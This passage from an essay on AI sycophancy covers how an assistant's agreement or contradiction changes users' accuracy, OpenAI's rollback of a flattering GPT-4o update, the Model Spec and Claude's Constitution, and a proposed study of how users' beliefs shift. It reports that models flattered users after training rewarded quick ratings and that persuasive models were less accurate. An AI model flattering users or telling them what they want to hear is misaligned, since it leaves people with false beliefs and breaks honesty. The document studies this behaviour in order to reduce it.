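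The risk of losing users depends on how an assistant is made less agreeable. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred approval to condemnation, but in the thirty decision tasks, they did not prefer a chatbot with extra flattery to an ordinary one. A developer may therefore lose few users by removing excess praise, but could lose many if the assistant routinely opposes them.

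The assistant will also talk some people out of correct answers. When half the contradicted users in the example switch, 16 move from a wrong answer to the right one and 6 move the other way. The net gain depends on the assistant being more accurate than the people it advises. If it were right 50% of the time and every contradicted user switched, accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%.

Deferring to an assistant is especially likely to make experts less accurate. If a specialist is rightly 90% sure of an answer and an independent assistant that is right 80% of the time disagrees, the specialist should still be about 69% sure. They should therefore keep their answer unless the assistant offers a good reason to change it. Evidence also helps here because the specialist can check it, instead of only deciding whose judgment to trust.

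When an assistant is wrong, it can do more damage if it is persuasive. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Correcting false beliefs doesn't require that tradeoff, because debunking worked about as well when Costello and colleagues told the AI to inform people as when they told it to persuade them. Developers should judge an assistant by how accurate its users' beliefs become, because rewarding it for changing minds would also reward it for convincing people of false claims.

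### Settled views on questions of value

The opening calculation assumes that the question has a correct answer. Suppose a woman has decided to care for her father at home instead of moving him to a nursing home, and asks for help planning it. She may have spent months weighing her duty to him against her career. An assistant that reopens that question would be replacing her priorities with others, not correcting an error, and she will live with the consequences.

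The assistant also knows only what she has told it. She may have left out a promise to her father or a history with her siblings because neither had anything to do with planning. An assistant used by hundreds of millions of people could also push all of them toward the same values, which no individual friend or counselor could do.

OpenAI makes a related argument about its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions very broadly. This argument about obedience also applies to advice that presses one set of values on everybody.

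The assistant can respect her decision and help with the plan without praising the decision or telling her it is right. If no fact could show that her choice is right, the assistant has no basis for making her more certain of it.

Many questions of value also depend on facts. If a user believes that the state will pay for a night nurse and it won't, the assistant should tell her, even if that makes her reconsider her decision. Cases are harder when a user calls something a matter of values to avoid a factual objection, or when the decision mainly affects someone else. In a quarrel, for example, respecting one person's settled view could mean ignoring the other's interests. The assistant can mention those interests once without pressing the user to change their mind.

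### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI explained that it trains models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies overly supportive but disingenuous. Roth, in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, reports that OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened OpenAI's fuller explanation to the analysis engineers write after a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

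This explanation fits the experiments in which people gave better ratings to an AI that took their side. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users personalize the model. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a rating given seconds after a reply, but someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never corrects them. Personalization may also make the problem worse, since the research Zewe describes found that such features often make models more agreeable.

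OpenAI had already told its models to be less agreeable before the rollback. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes an early 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI wanted the model to act like a "firm sounding board" and not a sponge that gives out praise. The rollback therefore shows that a written rule doesn't prevent sycophancy if the training rewards it.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Users can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines, just by implying what they want, but they can override user-level defaults only with explicit instructions. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity at the user level so that hints about what the user would like don't change the model's account of the facts.

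An assistant can usually tell help from sycophancy by whether the user asked for a one-sided answer or only stated a belief. A user who writes "I think it's just a cold" hasn't asked for agreement, so the assistant should give the same medical facts it would give if the user hadn't offered a guess. Arguing one side is helpful when a user asks for the strongest case for their side in a debate, because they know the answer will be one-sided.

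On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, which is the foundation, limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

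The updated Model Spec also covers settled views. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. For instance, the email example doesn't specify how often the model should repeat a concern.

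In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to be very helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring. It wants Claude to tell the truth diplomatically without sacrificing honesty, and it objects to deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the text, list honesty as part of being "broadly ethical", separately from being helpful. A pleasant but evasive reply to someone with a bad plan would therefore fail Anthropic's standard even if the user liked it.

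Both companies' models fall short of these aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec. Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, which found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these subjects as exceptions to the general pattern. Users can rarely check an answer on them, and a model meant to respect users' values can easily end up agreeing with their factual claims too.

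### An evaluation based on users' beliefs

Developers can test whether a model's replies are sycophantic without users, but such tests don't measure how the replies affect people's beliefs. A fuller evaluation would randomly assign people to the current assistant, a revised one or no chat. Everyone would first answer two-option questions with known answers by marking a slider that runs from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. They would answer again after the conversation or, in the no-chat group, after an unrelated task of the same length.

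The slider records the size and direction of each person's belief change. Researchers should report these changes separately for people the assistant agreed with and people it contradicted. The two groups differ from the start, since contradicted people are more often wrong and may be less sure. For a fair comparison, the researchers could send the no-chat group's first answers and reasons to the assistant without showing anyone the replies. This would identify the people the assistant would have contradicted, and those people's second ratings would show how much belief drifts without advice.

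For accuracy, the evaluation should separately count how many people move from wrong to right and how many move from right to wrong. A net gain of 10 people could come from an assistant that corrects 10 and misleads none, or from one that corrects 30 and misleads 20.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy is not enough to measure calibration, so it is useful to add the average squared error, often called the Brier score. This is the squared difference between each person's confidence and the truth (1 if their answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), averaged over everyone. Lower scores are better. The table applies it to the 100 users.

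| Situation | Overconfidence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 10 points | 0.250 |
| Assistant always agrees | 20 points | 0.280 |
| Honest assistant, nobody switches | 15.6 points | 0.238 |
| Honest assistant, half the contradicted users switch | 5.6 points | 0.198 |

When nobody switches, the honest assistant makes users more overconfident on average, but their error falls slightly because most of the added confidence goes to users who are right. A developer who measured only overconfidence would conclude that users were better off without the assistant.

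The researchers should ask the same questions again after about ten days and two months, without the assistant, because some political persuasion fades within days, while the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months. They should also add new questions, because Jaidka and colleagues found that people who had used a fact-checking chatbot later did worse relative to the control group. The analysis should include people who quit during the conversation. At the last follow-up, participants could choose which assistant to use next, which would show how many people the revised assistant drives away.

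The study would need about 1,470 independent answers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Answers to questions of value can't be scored for accuracy, so they need a different test. Researchers could randomly vary which of two defensible options the assistant leans toward, then check whether people's final choices shift in the same direction. If they do, the assistant is steering people on matters it should leave to them. Researchers could also ask participants for the best reason against their choice and, two months later, ask whether they still stand by that choice.
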